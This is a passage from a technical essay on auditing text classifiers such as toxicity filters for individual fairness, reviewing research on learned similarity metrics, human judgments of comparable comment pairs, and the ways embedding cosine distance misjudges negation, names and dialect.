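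exp(d(i, j)²) / (exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²))

If the squared distance is 2 to j and 1 to k, the expert correctly chooses k about 73 per cent of the time. This figure approaches 50 per cent as the two distances get closer to each other.

Olson and colleagues trained classifiers to be fair under the recovered distances, and in tests these classifiers were almost equally fair under the true distances, differing by less than 1 per cent. But a program generated all the answers from a known distance. The tests with 120 synthetic individuals used more than 800,000 answers, which would take a person over 2,300 hours at ten seconds each. The simulated mistakes were also independent of one another, unlike the shared prejudices that Fleisher warned about.

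### Weighting the features

Mukherjee and colleagues start from an embedding φ(x) and learn how much each part of it should count:

d(x₁, x₂) = (φ(x₁) − φ(x₂))ᵀ Σ (φ(x₁) − φ(x₂))

Here Σ is a square table of weights, chosen so that the result is never negative. The formula gives the square of a Mahalanobis distance. When Σ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, this is the square of ordinary straight-line distance.

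Suppose an embedding has only two features. The first rises with hostility, and the second depends on which religion the comment mentions. The "Christian" comment from the school fair is at (0.2, 0.1) and the "Muslim" one is at (0.3, 0.9), so they differ by 0.1 in the first feature and 0.8 in the second.

Equal weights: 1 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.8² = 0.65

Zero weight on religion: 1 × 0.1² + 0 × 0.8² = 0.01

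With the second set of weights, the two comments are close, so the filter's operator can't use the mention of religion to justify a large gap in their scores.

In a real embedding, information about the group is spread over many numbers, so the direction that needs zero weight is usually a mixture of features. If a is a unit vector in that direction and I is the identity matrix, the right weights are Σ = I − aaᵀ. For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8), two inputs that differ by (0.3, 0.4) differ only along a, so their distance becomes 0. Two inputs that differ by (0.4, −0.3), which is at a right angle to a, stay as far apart as before.

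Mukherjee and colleagues propose two ways to find the weights. FACE takes groups of items that people regard as comparable, finds the directions in which the members of each group differ most, and gives those directions zero weight. EXPLORE uses pairs that people have marked as comparable or not. It assumes that the probability of a "comparable" verdict is 2/(1 + eᵈ), which is 1 at d = 0, about 0.54 at d = 1 and about 0.1 at d = 3, and finds the weights that make the recorded verdicts most likely. EXPLORE tolerates inconsistent verdicts better, while FACE makes better use of clean data, but if the members of a group also differ in relevant ways, FACE ignores some of those differences too.

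The FACE experiment used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City, on the grounds that a system screening CVs should treat all names alike. FACE and EXPLORE each removed five of seven racist or sexist associations from a set of word embeddings. In a separate test on income data, a classifier trained with a distance from EXPLORE kept 98.7 per cent of its predictions the same when gender and race changed, compared with 86.5 per cent for an ordinary classifier. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high earners and on low earners, was 79.4 per cent, compared with 82.9 per cent for the ordinary classifier.

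No panel of people judged the pairs in these tests. For the income data, Mukherjee and colleagues counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less. This takes little work, but the distance then reflects any injustice in the records. An underpaid woman who earns less than $50,000 would not be comparable with a man who earns more than that for the same job.

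### Pairs without a distance

Lahoti and colleagues think that people can't reliably say how similar two individuals are, but can often say whether they are equally deserving. They record these answers in a graph, in which a line joins two individuals who should receive equal treatment. A computer then gives each individual i a new list of numbers zᵢ, so as to minimise

(1 − γ) Σ Wˣᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + γ Σ Wᶠᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

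Each Σ sums over all pairs. The weight Wˣ is large when two records are near neighbours in the original data, and Wᶠ is 1 when the graph joins two people and 0 otherwise. A higher γ gives the human judgments more influence relative to the data. Another constraint stops the computer from giving everyone the same numbers. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on the new numbers and needs no human judgments about people who arrive later.

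Lahoti and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which American neighbourhoods were violent. They collected residents' one-to-five-star safety ratings for about 1,500 communities and treated communities with equivalent average ratings as similar. The classifier's consistency on these similar pairs was 68 per cent with all the ratings and 59 per cent with a tenth of them. Using the ratings also made the classifier less accurate, because they often disagreed with the crime records. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that residents tend to think well of their own area.

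For COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, they used rankings instead of human judges, because they thought it virtually impossible for a person to compare African American defendants with others without bringing in historic bias. They ranked each group separately by the tool's own risk scores and joined people at the same rank, so that the riskiest tenth of one group matched the riskiest tenth of the other. This avoids judgments across groups, but the whole graph depends on the assumption that people at the same rank deserve the same treatment whatever their actual risk.

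In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) asked 43 undergraduates to compare COMPAS defendants. Each participant saw 50 pairs and could answer that the two must get the same outcome, that A must do at least as well as B, that B must do at least as well as A, or that there was no constraint. The answers were then used as constraints in training the classifier. The method can also pool several people's answers, giving more weight to those that more people share, but in this study Jung and colleagues treated each participant as the only judge. Since no one computes a distance, the answers don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, Fleisher's admissions committee could say that Claire with the extra points must do at least as well as Claire without them, and impose no constraint between either version and Bridget.

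All these methods leave most pairs without a human judgment. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) works with network data in which only some similarities are known. It alternates between enforcing fairness on the known pairs and predicting which other pairs are similar. Each round adds the pairs most likely to be similar, plus some random ones to reach parts of the network that have no judgments. This may be a good way to train a model, but an auditor could hardly use a randomly chosen pair as evidence that a firm treats similar people unequally.

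### Ratings by former jurors

People already rate loan applicants, job candidates and defendants one at a time, so learning similarity from those ratings would be convenient. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) tried this with 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each participant estimated, on a five-point scale, how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend within two years, and said whether each defendant should get bail. The task took over an hour on average.

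Wang and colleagues counted defendants as similar if they had the same or similar ratings. They fitted three kinds of Mahalanobis distance to 140 defendants and tested the distances on the other 60. The learned distances were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours, but they did much better on comparisons, such as which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

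A more basic problem is that the jurors were asked to estimate risk rather than who deserved equal treatment. If they overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants, the learned distance will separate Black and white defendants who are equally dangerous, and a classifier with the same bias will pass the test. Jurors also made different bail decisions from the same risk estimate. On average, they would have given bail to 18.9 per cent of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but the rate for individual jurors ranged from 0 to 76.5 per cent.

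### Comments and asymmetric counterfactuals

An auditor of a toxicity filter who skips surveys and treats every identity swap as a pair of similar comments will mishandle asymmetric counterfactuals, which are swaps that change the meaning so that the two texts do not deserve the same output. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev et al., 2022) gives the example "I don't like this movie. It is so old", with "old" replaced by "gay". The original complains about a film, while the altered version uses a group's name as an insult. A distance that gives zero weight to every group-related direction could still place the two very close together.

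To find out which swaps people consider fair comparisons, Dorner and colleagues generated 100,000 candidate pairs from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with toxicity labels. They produced 42,500 pairs by word replacement, using long lists of terms for each group. They produced another 42,500 by style transfer, in which one neural network blanks out the words that reveal the group and a second fills the gaps with text about a different group. For the remaining 15,000, they used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, mainly by instructing it to rewrite a comment to be about another group.

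They then showed samples of the pairs to crowdworkers in the United States, who first had to pass a test with obvious answers. For each pair, the workers imagined a moderator who deletes one comment and keeps the other. They could call this unfair whichever comment was deleted, acceptable only if it was the first, acceptable only if it was the second, or acceptable either way.

In one study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs that swapped male and female, Christian and Muslim, or black and white. A majority called unequal treatment unfair for 97.5 per cent of the word replacements, 96.2 per cent of the style-transfer pairs and 93.7 per cent of the GPT-3 pairs. On a test set of 500 pairs drawn from the whole pool, with five workers per pair, majorities wanted equal treatment for only 78.8 per cent. The wider pool included swaps between different kinds of group, which probably explains much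 of the drop. One pair turned "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" into a question to "You Hindus". Workers often saw no need to treat such pairs alike, because the new version can sound mocking.

Paying workers to judge all 100,000 pairs would have cost too much, so Dorner and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier to predict the verdicts. They trained it on 5,490 judged pairs, most with a single verdict, and the program selected the pairs for which its predictions were least certain. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of only 66.7 per cent, where guessing gives 50. It correctly classified 86.8 per cent of the pairs that deserved equal treatment but only 46.6 per cent of those that didn't, so an auditor who relied on it would have accepted more than half of the unsuitable pairs as tests for bias.

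They also trained toxicity classifiers with a penalty for giving different outputs to the two comments in a pair. The table shows how often these classifiers made the same decision about both comments in new pairs.

| Pairs used in training | Same decision, swaps of 50 identity terms | Same decision, style-transfer pairs | Balanced accuracy on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
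| Swaps of 50 identity terms | 98.3% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Style transfer | 95.3% | 95.4% | 85.9% |
| All three methods | 95.5% | 94.9% | 85.0% |

A classifier trained on word swaps gives different decisions in 1.7 per cent of word-swap pairs, but in 13.7 per cent of style-transfer pairs. An audit that used only word swaps would therefore make the problem look almost solved. Because the result depends on which similar pairs are chosen, an auditor should use at least one kind of pair that the developer didn't train on. Removing the pairs that the similarity classifier rejected made no clear difference. Dorner and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the pairs were suitable anyway.

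### Language models as judges

Those results come from small models and GPT-3, but newer language models can judge some pairs well. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding irrelevant features that sway text classifiers, uses a language model to accept only the edited texts whose correct label it judges to be unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label was unchanged in 94. For edits of Civil Comments, the figure was 49 out of 50.

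This is an easier test than the one in 2022. The edits were small, and the reviewer looked only at those the model had accepted, so the audit doesn't show how many good pairs the model rejected. The model also did worse on a benchmark of examples that people disagree about. An auditor can probably use such a model to discard obviously unsuitable pairs, but it will be least reliable on the contested ones, where the auditor most needs help.

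Language models can also compare long texts. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) uses Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B to break chatbot responses into separate claims and check them against each other. On synthetic data, this matched the known answers significantly more often than the next best method, which compared embeddings. The paper applies the method to outputs, but an auditor could try it on inputs.

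In *Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an embedding matches each of 1,273 medical exam questions with its nearest neighbour. A language model then reads both questions, picks out the clinical features that matter, and is meant to answer similar questions consistently. In one pair, it treated a difference in the patients' ages as irrelevant. Accuracy rose from 68 to 84 per cent, but better exam answers don't establish that the model would correctly judge whether age, sex or race matters in a decision about a real patient.

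### Whose judgment counts

Workers in the 2022 study disagreed a good deal, which the majority verdicts don't show. In the test set of 500 pairs, 78.8 per cent of the majority verdicts called for equal treatment, but only 70.9 per cent of the individual answers did. If three workers out of five want equal treatment, a majority rule includes the pair, but a rule requiring unanimity excludes it. Dorner and colleagues mention the stricter option of requiring equal treatment whenever even one person thinks it necessary. Changing the voting rule could therefore change a filter's measured bias even if its scores stayed the same.

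It also matters who makes the judgments. Dorner and colleagues point out that their workers all lived in the United States and were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people most directly affected. For the 500 pairs, they asked what the average American would think, which is a question about prevailing opinion. They advise against using the labels directly to evaluate fairness in high-stakes moderation, and recommend collecting judgments from experts and affected people.

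According to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), data scientists usually choose the fairness metric and the groups, and the affected people have no say. Who chooses can change what gets measured. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) cites earlier research in which experts relied on group statistics while the people affected put more emphasis on fairness between individuals. But affected people also disagree with one another. Jung and colleagues found great variation among their 43 students. In *I think this is fair* (2025), lay participants set strict but differing limits on acceptable unfairness, and some changed their priorities as they thought more about the task. An arbiter whose judgments never change, like Ilvento's, may therefore be hard to find.

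One response is to satisfy everybody, and *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) works out the possible drawbacks. Its method uses separate judgments of similarity and tolerance. In one example, which applies equally well to comments, four items, A, B, C and D, have evenly spaced scores. One panel wants A and B to be within 0.17 of each other, and C and D as well, while another panel wants this only for B and C.

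| | A | B | C | D | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | |
| First panel satisfied | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Second panel satisfied | 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Both satisfied | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Satisfying both panels requires a change three times as large as satisfying either one alone, because their limits together form a chain from A to D. With n items, the change can be up to n − 1 times as large. If A is harmless and D is a threat, the filter becomes much worse at telling them apart, although neither panel asked for that.

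Shah also ran studies of similarity judgments and acceptable score gaps on COMPAS data, and treats who sits on the panel as a design choice. Letting each community judge only its own members would avoid some arguments, but it would leave out comparisons between communities, which matter most for bias. Shah notes that a classifier could then give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without breaking any rule.

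Judgments across groups can also reflect the annotators' own prejudice. Ilvento's arbiter is free only of explicit biases, and Fleisher objected that implicit ones would survive the averaging. None of the fitting procedures can distinguish a prejudice that most annotators share from a standard that they share. The crowdworkers' four possible answers allow a partial check, because two of them record which comment would be more justifiable to delete. If workers regularly choose the version about Muslims when the rest of the sentence is harmless, the auditor has found a bias in the panel and should not build it into the measure.

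## Where embedding distance departs from human judgment

People can judge only a small share of the pairs that an audit needs, so auditors of text classifiers usually use embedding distance instead. Some texts lie close together in the embedding but deserve different outputs, such as a statement and its negation, and a good classifier looks biased when it treats them differently. Other texts deserve the same output but can lie far apart, such as the same remark written in two dialects, so the audit can miss a classifier's bias against one of the dialects.

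### What an embedding model learns to place together

Counting the words that differ between two texts is a cruder measure than embedding distance. Yeo and Chen (2020), in *Defining and Evaluating Fair Natural Language Generation*, applied individual fairness to programs that complete sentences, and noted that by this measure "woman" is as far from "man" as from "potato". Embeddings do better because developers train embedding models on examples of related texts.

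The usual method is contrastive training. The developer collects a large number of pairs, such as a question and a page that answers it, or two wordings of one sentence. For each text a, the model has to pick out its partner p from a batch of other texts, and the developer adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−log( exp(s(a, p)/t) / Σ exp(s(a, x)/t) )

Here s is cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance, and t is a small constant. The sum covers the partner and all the other texts in the batch.

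Suppose the temperature t is 0.05 and "The horse is white" has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, "The horse has a white coat". If the only other text in the batch is a sentence about tax law, with a similarity of 0.2, the loss is about 0.000006. Training then has almost nothing left to correct, even though the model only had to tell the topics apart. If the batch instead contained "The horse is not white", with a similarity of 0.85, the loss would be 1.3 and training would push that sentence away from "The horse is white". Random batches rarely contain such a sentence. Some developers add contradictions, but these help only with the kinds of contradiction they cover.

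For most uses, an embedding should learn topic. Someone who searches for "do polar bears hibernate" is well served by a page explaining that most of them don't. People often prioritize topic too when they rate similarity. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale behind a standard set of rated sentence pairs, where 0.2 means that two texts share a topic but aren't equivalent, and 0.8 means that they differ only in unimportant details. The scale has no rule for negation. But a toxicity filter has to respond to what a comment says about its subject, which can depend on a single word.

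### False neighbours

Cao tested eight embedding models, along with two older ones for comparison, on those rated pairs. Cao used a program to add or remove a "not" in the first sentence of each pair, then checked whether the embedding of the original sentence was closer to that of its negation or to that of the second sentence. When people had rated the two original sentences as very dissimilar, the negation was closer in 99.27 per cent of cases. This is partly to be expected, because a sentence has more in common with its negation than with a sentence about something else. The pairs that people had rated as near-equivalent are a better test, and there the negation was still closer than the paraphrase in almost 23 per cent of cases.

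One of Cao's examples is the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People gave a reworded version a similarity of 0.96 to the original. One widely used model gave the reworded version 0.88 and a negated version 0.96.

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, found the same reversal in a long sentence from American federal regulations, which says that extra funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. This is a single example, computed with SONAR, an embedding model from 2023. Cao's models also date from 2024 or earlier, so an auditor with a newer model would have to repeat the test, which takes a few minutes.

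Cosine similarity can easily stay high when negation reverses a text's meaning. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, interpret it as a sum of similarities over separate axes of meaning, so a change on one axis may have little effect on the total. Imagine an embedding with 100 such axes and a value of 0.1 on each. Its length is 1, and each axis contributes 0.01 to its similarity with itself. If negating the text reverses the sign on one axis and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the similarity between the original and negated texts is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

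Shared names can also bring texts with different meanings close together in embedding space. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) wrote a two-sentence story in which Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second version describes the same events in different words and renames the character Jelani. In a third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models placed the first story closer to the third than to the second.

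Enforcing consistency on false neighbours makes a classifier worse. Take the invented comments "Muslims should be allowed to vote here" and "Muslims should not be allowed to vote here", and suppose they are 0.02 apart. With the constant L = 2.5 from the school-fair example, the Lipschitz condition lets their scores differ by at most 0.05. Ideally the first comment would score 0 and the second 1. If h and k are their actual scores, the total error is

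h + (1 − k) = 1 − (k − h) ≥ 0.95.

A filter that gives every comment the same score has a total error of 1, so requiring similar scores for similar comments allows almost no improvement on a useless filter. A developer who penalizes inconsistency on pairs that differ only by the word "not" trains the filter to ignore that word. An auditor who counts violations would then rank that filter above one that scores negated sentences correctly.

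### Missed neighbours

Suppose the embedding distance between a remark in African American English and the same remark in standard American English is 0.4. If L is 2, the condition allows their scores to differ by up to 0.8. A filter can score the standard version 0.1 and the dialect version 0.9, remove only the dialect version, and still satisfy the condition. If the embedding model learned this distance from text in which writers treat the dialect as a sign of aggression, the test misses the filter's bias because the distance itself is biased.

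Recent measurements suggest that 0.4 is too pessimistic for dialect. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used EmbeddingGemma, a small embedding model from Google, to compare tweets in African American English with human rewrites in standard English. The average similarity was 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Versions that a rule-based program produced in five dialects all averaged above 0.98. Changing names lowered similarity more. Manchanda and Shivaswamy made 20 copies of each of a set of film and book summaries, gave the people and countries different names in each copy, and compared the copies. Average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 14 models.

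| Change to the text | Cosine similarity | Score gap allowed if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect version written by a program | above 0.98 | below 0.04 |
| Real tweet and its standard rewrite | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| New names, least affected model | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| New names, most affected model | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The rows come from different models and different kinds of text, so they show only the rough size of the problem. A summary may mention its hero a dozen times, while a short comment usually contains one name or none. Still, a gap of 0.64 from changing names is hard to defend in a filter. Manchanda and Shivaswamy also found that the effect persisted when they changed only people's names and took all the new names from one country.

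In Yang's figures, copies of the tweets in which a program had swapped about 5 per cent of the characters scored 0.956, so random typing errors moved the embedding less than dialect did. The dialects may be further apart inside other models. Yang trained simple classifiers using only the internal numbers of nine language models, and they told the two dialects apart at least 99 per cent of the time. That accuracy doesn't measure distance, but it is a reason to avoid measuring similarity inside the classifier under audit.

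When two inputs are close in a separate embedding, an auditor can count unequal outputs as a violation. Such outputs are common. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), changing the dialect changed the predicted sentiment of 13 to 48 per cent of posts, depending on the language model, even among posts whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back.

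### Group bias in the distance itself

An embedding can also place one group's name nearer to hostile language than another's. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* by comparing sentences about social groups with positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", and with negative ones. They fine-tuned three language models on harmful and harmless data and recorded how far each group moved towards the negative sentences. In 15 of 18 settings, this movement correlated with a change in biased output. They consider the wider evidence inconclusive on whether bias in a model's internal representations predicts bias in its behaviour.

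An association of this kind matters to an auditor even if the classifier never uses the embedding, because the embedding's bias against a group can widen the limit on score differences that was supposed to protect that group. Suppose the "Muslim" version of a harmless sentence lies at a straight-line distance of 0.9 from some insult and the "Christian" version lies 1.2 from it. By the triangle inequality, the two versions must be at least 0.3 apart, so with L = 2 the condition allows their scores to differ by 0.6 or more.

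If swapping "Methodist" for "Baptist" typically moves an embedding by 0.02, and swapping "Christian" for "Muslim" moves it by 0.10, then L = 2 allows output gaps of 0.04 and 0.20. The same rule is therefore five times as strict for the first pair of groups. Hostility could cause this difference, but the distances may also depend partly on how often the group terms appear in the training data. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine similarity over BERT embeddings understates how similar people consider frequent words to be.

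### What cosine similarity means for learned embeddings

These failures all concern what a model learned, but a separate objection is that cosine similarity may not be well defined for some models. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines recommender systems that have an embedding for each user and each film. These systems predict a user's interest in a film by taking the dot product of the two embeddings, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results.

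Rescaling embeddings can change their cosine similarity without changing the model's predictions. For example, if two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (2, 1), the predictions, which are the dot products of the user with each film, are 3 and 1. The cosine similarity of the films is 0. If we multiply the first number of every film by 3 and divide the first number of every user by 3, the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (⅔, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the similarity of the films is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both versions are equally good under some training methods, so the similarity depends on an accident of training. Steck and colleagues even found a rescaling that gives every pair of different films a similarity of 0 without changing the predictions.

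The same rescaling is possible in a text classifier's final layer. If a developer triples the same coordinate in every embedding and divides the corresponding weight by 3, every comment keeps its score, but the distances between comments change. An auditor who measures distance in each filter's own embeddings could therefore get different results for two filters that score every comment identically.

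Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training is at fault. If the developer requires every embedding to have length 1 during training, as contrastive methods commonly do, then rescaling a position usually breaks that requirement. Bouhsine's proof that rescaling always breaks it overlooks some special cases. The two films above are one such case, because a developer can shorten their embeddings to length 1 before and after the stretching and still change their similarity from 0 to 0.8. With a large and varied collection of texts, the developer can no longer do this. Bouhsine also concedes that shortening the embeddings after training doesn't help, since they already contain the accidental scaling.

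This answers Steck and colleagues for the models that auditors are most likely to use, but it doesn't make the similarities right for a particular decision. Bouhsine writes that sentence-transformers, a family of models trained in this way, give scores that reflect "genuine semantic relationships". Both of Cao's comparison models belong to that family, and they scored a paraphrase as more similar to the original than a negation only 71 and 74 per cent of the time.

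Replacing cosine with another formula helps only in some embedding spaces. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 formulas on 19 models, using seven collections of sentence pairs with human labels. In ten models, the embeddings varied fairly evenly in all directions, and the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in correlation with the labels. In the other nine, mostly plain language models without contrastive training, a few positions in the embedding accounted for much of the variation and dominated the cosine score. The best alternatives improved the correlation for these models by about 0.055. One of them compares only the rank order of the numbers in each embedding, which limits the effect of a few huge values. Parupudi suggests that cosine is at risk if a single position holds more than 1 per cent of the total variance. *Semantics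 at an Angle* (You, 2025) adds that cosine also fails when the length of an embedding carries meaning, because it ignores length.

The post *Cosine similarity does not satisfy the triangle inequality* indicates that arguments relying on that inequality can fail for cosine distance. For example, if three embeddings point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1 apart, which is more than the 0.59 total of the two smaller distances. Ilvento's method of bounding an unknown distance from two known ones would give wrong answers here. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 and using straight-line distance fixes this. Bouhsine shows that cosine distance is then exactly half the squared straight-line distance, so both measures rank all pairs in the same order. But a similarity of 0.98 is a cosine distance of 0.02 and a straight-line distance of 0.2, so an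 auditor who changes the formula has to choose L again.

### Similarity depends on direction and context

Even a perfect formula would have trouble matching human judgments, because these don't always behave like distances. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued this in 1977. People in Tversky's experiments judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. A distance can't reproduce that, since the distance from x to y is the same as from y to x. Tversky proposed instead that people compare lists of features:

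s(a, b) = θ · f(shared) − α · f(only in a) − β · f(only in b)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. If α is larger than β, people give more weight to the features of whichever item they are asking about. Suppose the features two countries share have a prominence of 5, the less prominent country's own features have 2, and the more prominent country's own features have 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The similarity of the less prominent country to the more prominent one is 5 − 1 − 0.6 = 3.4. The similarity of the more prominent country to the less prominent one is 5 − 3 − 0.2 = 1.8.

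This asymmetry is a smaller problem for an audit than for psychology, because if one comment deserves the same treatment as another, the reverse is also true. But survey respondents may answer "How similar is this comment to that one?" differently when the comments are swapped, so an auditor should show each pair in both orders or ask directly whether the two deserve the same treatment.

Context is harder to deal with. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. They tended to choose Sweden when the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary when the other options were Sweden and Norway. *Context Matters* (Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bear and a bull, which are similar as large animals but opposites on the stock market.

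Iordan and colleagues trained small embedding models on selected Wikipedia articles and compared their distances with people's ratings of how similar ten animals are. A model trained on 70 million words about nature had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. One trained on all of English Wikipedia, about 2 billion words, reached 0.15, and BERT reached 0.42. For vehicles the differences were much smaller, with 0.71 for a model trained on articles about transport and 0.67 for BERT. These models are old and were tested on single words, and current models handle context far better. But a general-purpose embedding still gives two comments the same distance whether the auditor wants to sort them by topic or decide which to remove.

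### Repairs

One fix is to change how much each dimension of the embedding counts. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for group-related directions, and Cao does it for negation. Cao uses triplets of a text, a paraphrase and a negation to calculate how much each dimension helps place the paraphrase closer to the text than the negation, and gives larger weights to the dimensions that help more. The embedding model stays the same, so an auditor can apply the weights only where negation matters.

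Cao tested this on a harder benchmark, in which a model has to find the true paraphrase among three sentences that combine negations with opposites. Guessing would score 33 per cent. The eight models averaged 59 per cent, and weights learned from 200 examples raised this to 74 per cent. Weights learned from simple negations instead raised the average by only about 2 points, so the method works best on the kind of sentence that supplied the triplets. To adapt it to toxicity, an auditor would need triplets built from real comments, each containing a comment, a rewording that keeps its meaning, and a small edit that changes the score it should receive.

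Some newer embedding models accept an instruction describing the task, which can help more with some models than others. One such model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 82 per cent on the harder benchmark without any new weights, while two others scored 59 and 55 per cent.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend deleting names before computing the embedding. An auditor could also replace every group term with a neutral placeholder, which would remove most of the group bias in the distance. But any two texts that differ only in a one-word identity term would then have a distance of 0, including asymmetric counterfactuals such as the film review that became an insult when "old" was changed to "gay".

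Entailment checks avoid embedding distance. An entailment model takes two texts and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If each text implies the other, they mean the same thing. This should catch a "not" that reverses the meaning, but its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the subject. In a medical test, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting*) found that a checker they had trained for the purpose was right 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for GPT-4 and 27.0 per cent for a standard entailment model. The last two are old models, so the figures are out of date, but training on the right kind of text probably still helps.

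Entailment is also limited in bias audits because a strict check would reject every identity swap. "We met a Christian couple", for example, doesn't imply "We met a Muslim couple". Entailment is better suited to dialect versions and rewordings, where the two texts should mean the same thing.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one embedding space so that users can search for pictures by description. Searches for an object and searches for its absence ranked the images in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. For a query such as "no umbrella", a picture without an umbrella outranked a picture with one only 11.2 per cent of the time. Versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained specifically on negation reached at most 19 per cent.

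The caption's embedding contained information about the "no". Alshehri and colleagues split it into a part that the embeddings of the named objects could account for and a remainder. For single negations, the remainder alone ranked pictures correctly 68 per cent of the time, but it was so small that the objects dominated the comparison. Accuracy rose to 88.7 per cent when they instead used CLIP to estimate the probability p that the object was present and calculated 1 − p outside the comparison. But the embedding doesn't always contain usable information about negation. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it didn't help.

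CLIP compares captions with pictures, so this is only indirect evidence about comparing two comments. Cao's results support the same conclusion, since new weights could not have improved the embeddings if they contained no information about negation. An auditor could similarly separate topic from stance by counting two comments as neighbours only if their embeddings are close and a second model finds that they take the same position on their subject. That model can also make mistakes, including biased ones, so the combined rule needs testing as much as the distance does.

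### Validating a distance

The most reliable way to check whether a distance suits an audit is to compare it with human judgments on a sample of pairs. The sample should contain the kinds of pair the audit will use, such as identity swaps, dialect versions and rewordings, along with small edits that change the meaning. Random pairs are of little use because two unrelated harmless comments deserve the same decision, so they would count as missed neighbours without revealing anything about the distance. The sample must also include pairs at every distance, because missed neighbours are far apart and a sample of close pairs would contain none.

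Several people then judge each pair, without seeing its distance or the classifier's scores. They answer whether it would be unfair to remove one comment and keep the other. For each radius r, the largest distance at which two inputs count as similar, the auditor calculates two rates:

False neighbours: the share of pairs within r that deserve different outputs

Missed neighbours: the share of pairs deserving the same output that lie beyond r

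Here is an invented result for 400 pairs, of which people said that 300 deserve the same output and 100 don't.

| Radius | Same output, within radius | Different output, within radius | False neighbours | Missed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 150 | 40 | 21% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 240 | 60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 285 | 90 | 24% | 5% |

In this sample, shrinking the radius from 0.10 to 0.02 discards good pairs faster than bad ones, because negations are among the closest pairs. The larger radius therefore keeps more good pairs and has a lower false-neighbour rate. That rate is 20 per cent of 300 pairs, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the auditor chose the radius because it did well on these pairs, the published rates should come from a fresh sample.

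The auditor should also break down the missed neighbours by group. Suppose that 60 of the 300 pairs that deserve the same output are dialect versions. At a radius of 0.10, the distance misses 30 of these and 30 of the other 240. The overall miss rate is 20 per cent, but it is 50 per cent for dialect pairs and 12.5 per cent for the rest. An audit with this distance would therefore overlook half of the pairs in which dialect speakers might have a complaint. The auditor could enlarge the radius for dialect pairs or use human labels for them instead of the distance.

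The false-neighbour rate also provides a baseline for interpreting the audit's violation rate. If 20 per cent of the pairs within the radius deserve different outputs, a filter that makes no mistakes could still produce violations in up to 20 per cent of all those pairs. A measured violation rate of 18 per cent would therefore not be evidence of bias until people had examined the violating pairs.

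## Obtaining pairs of inputs to compare

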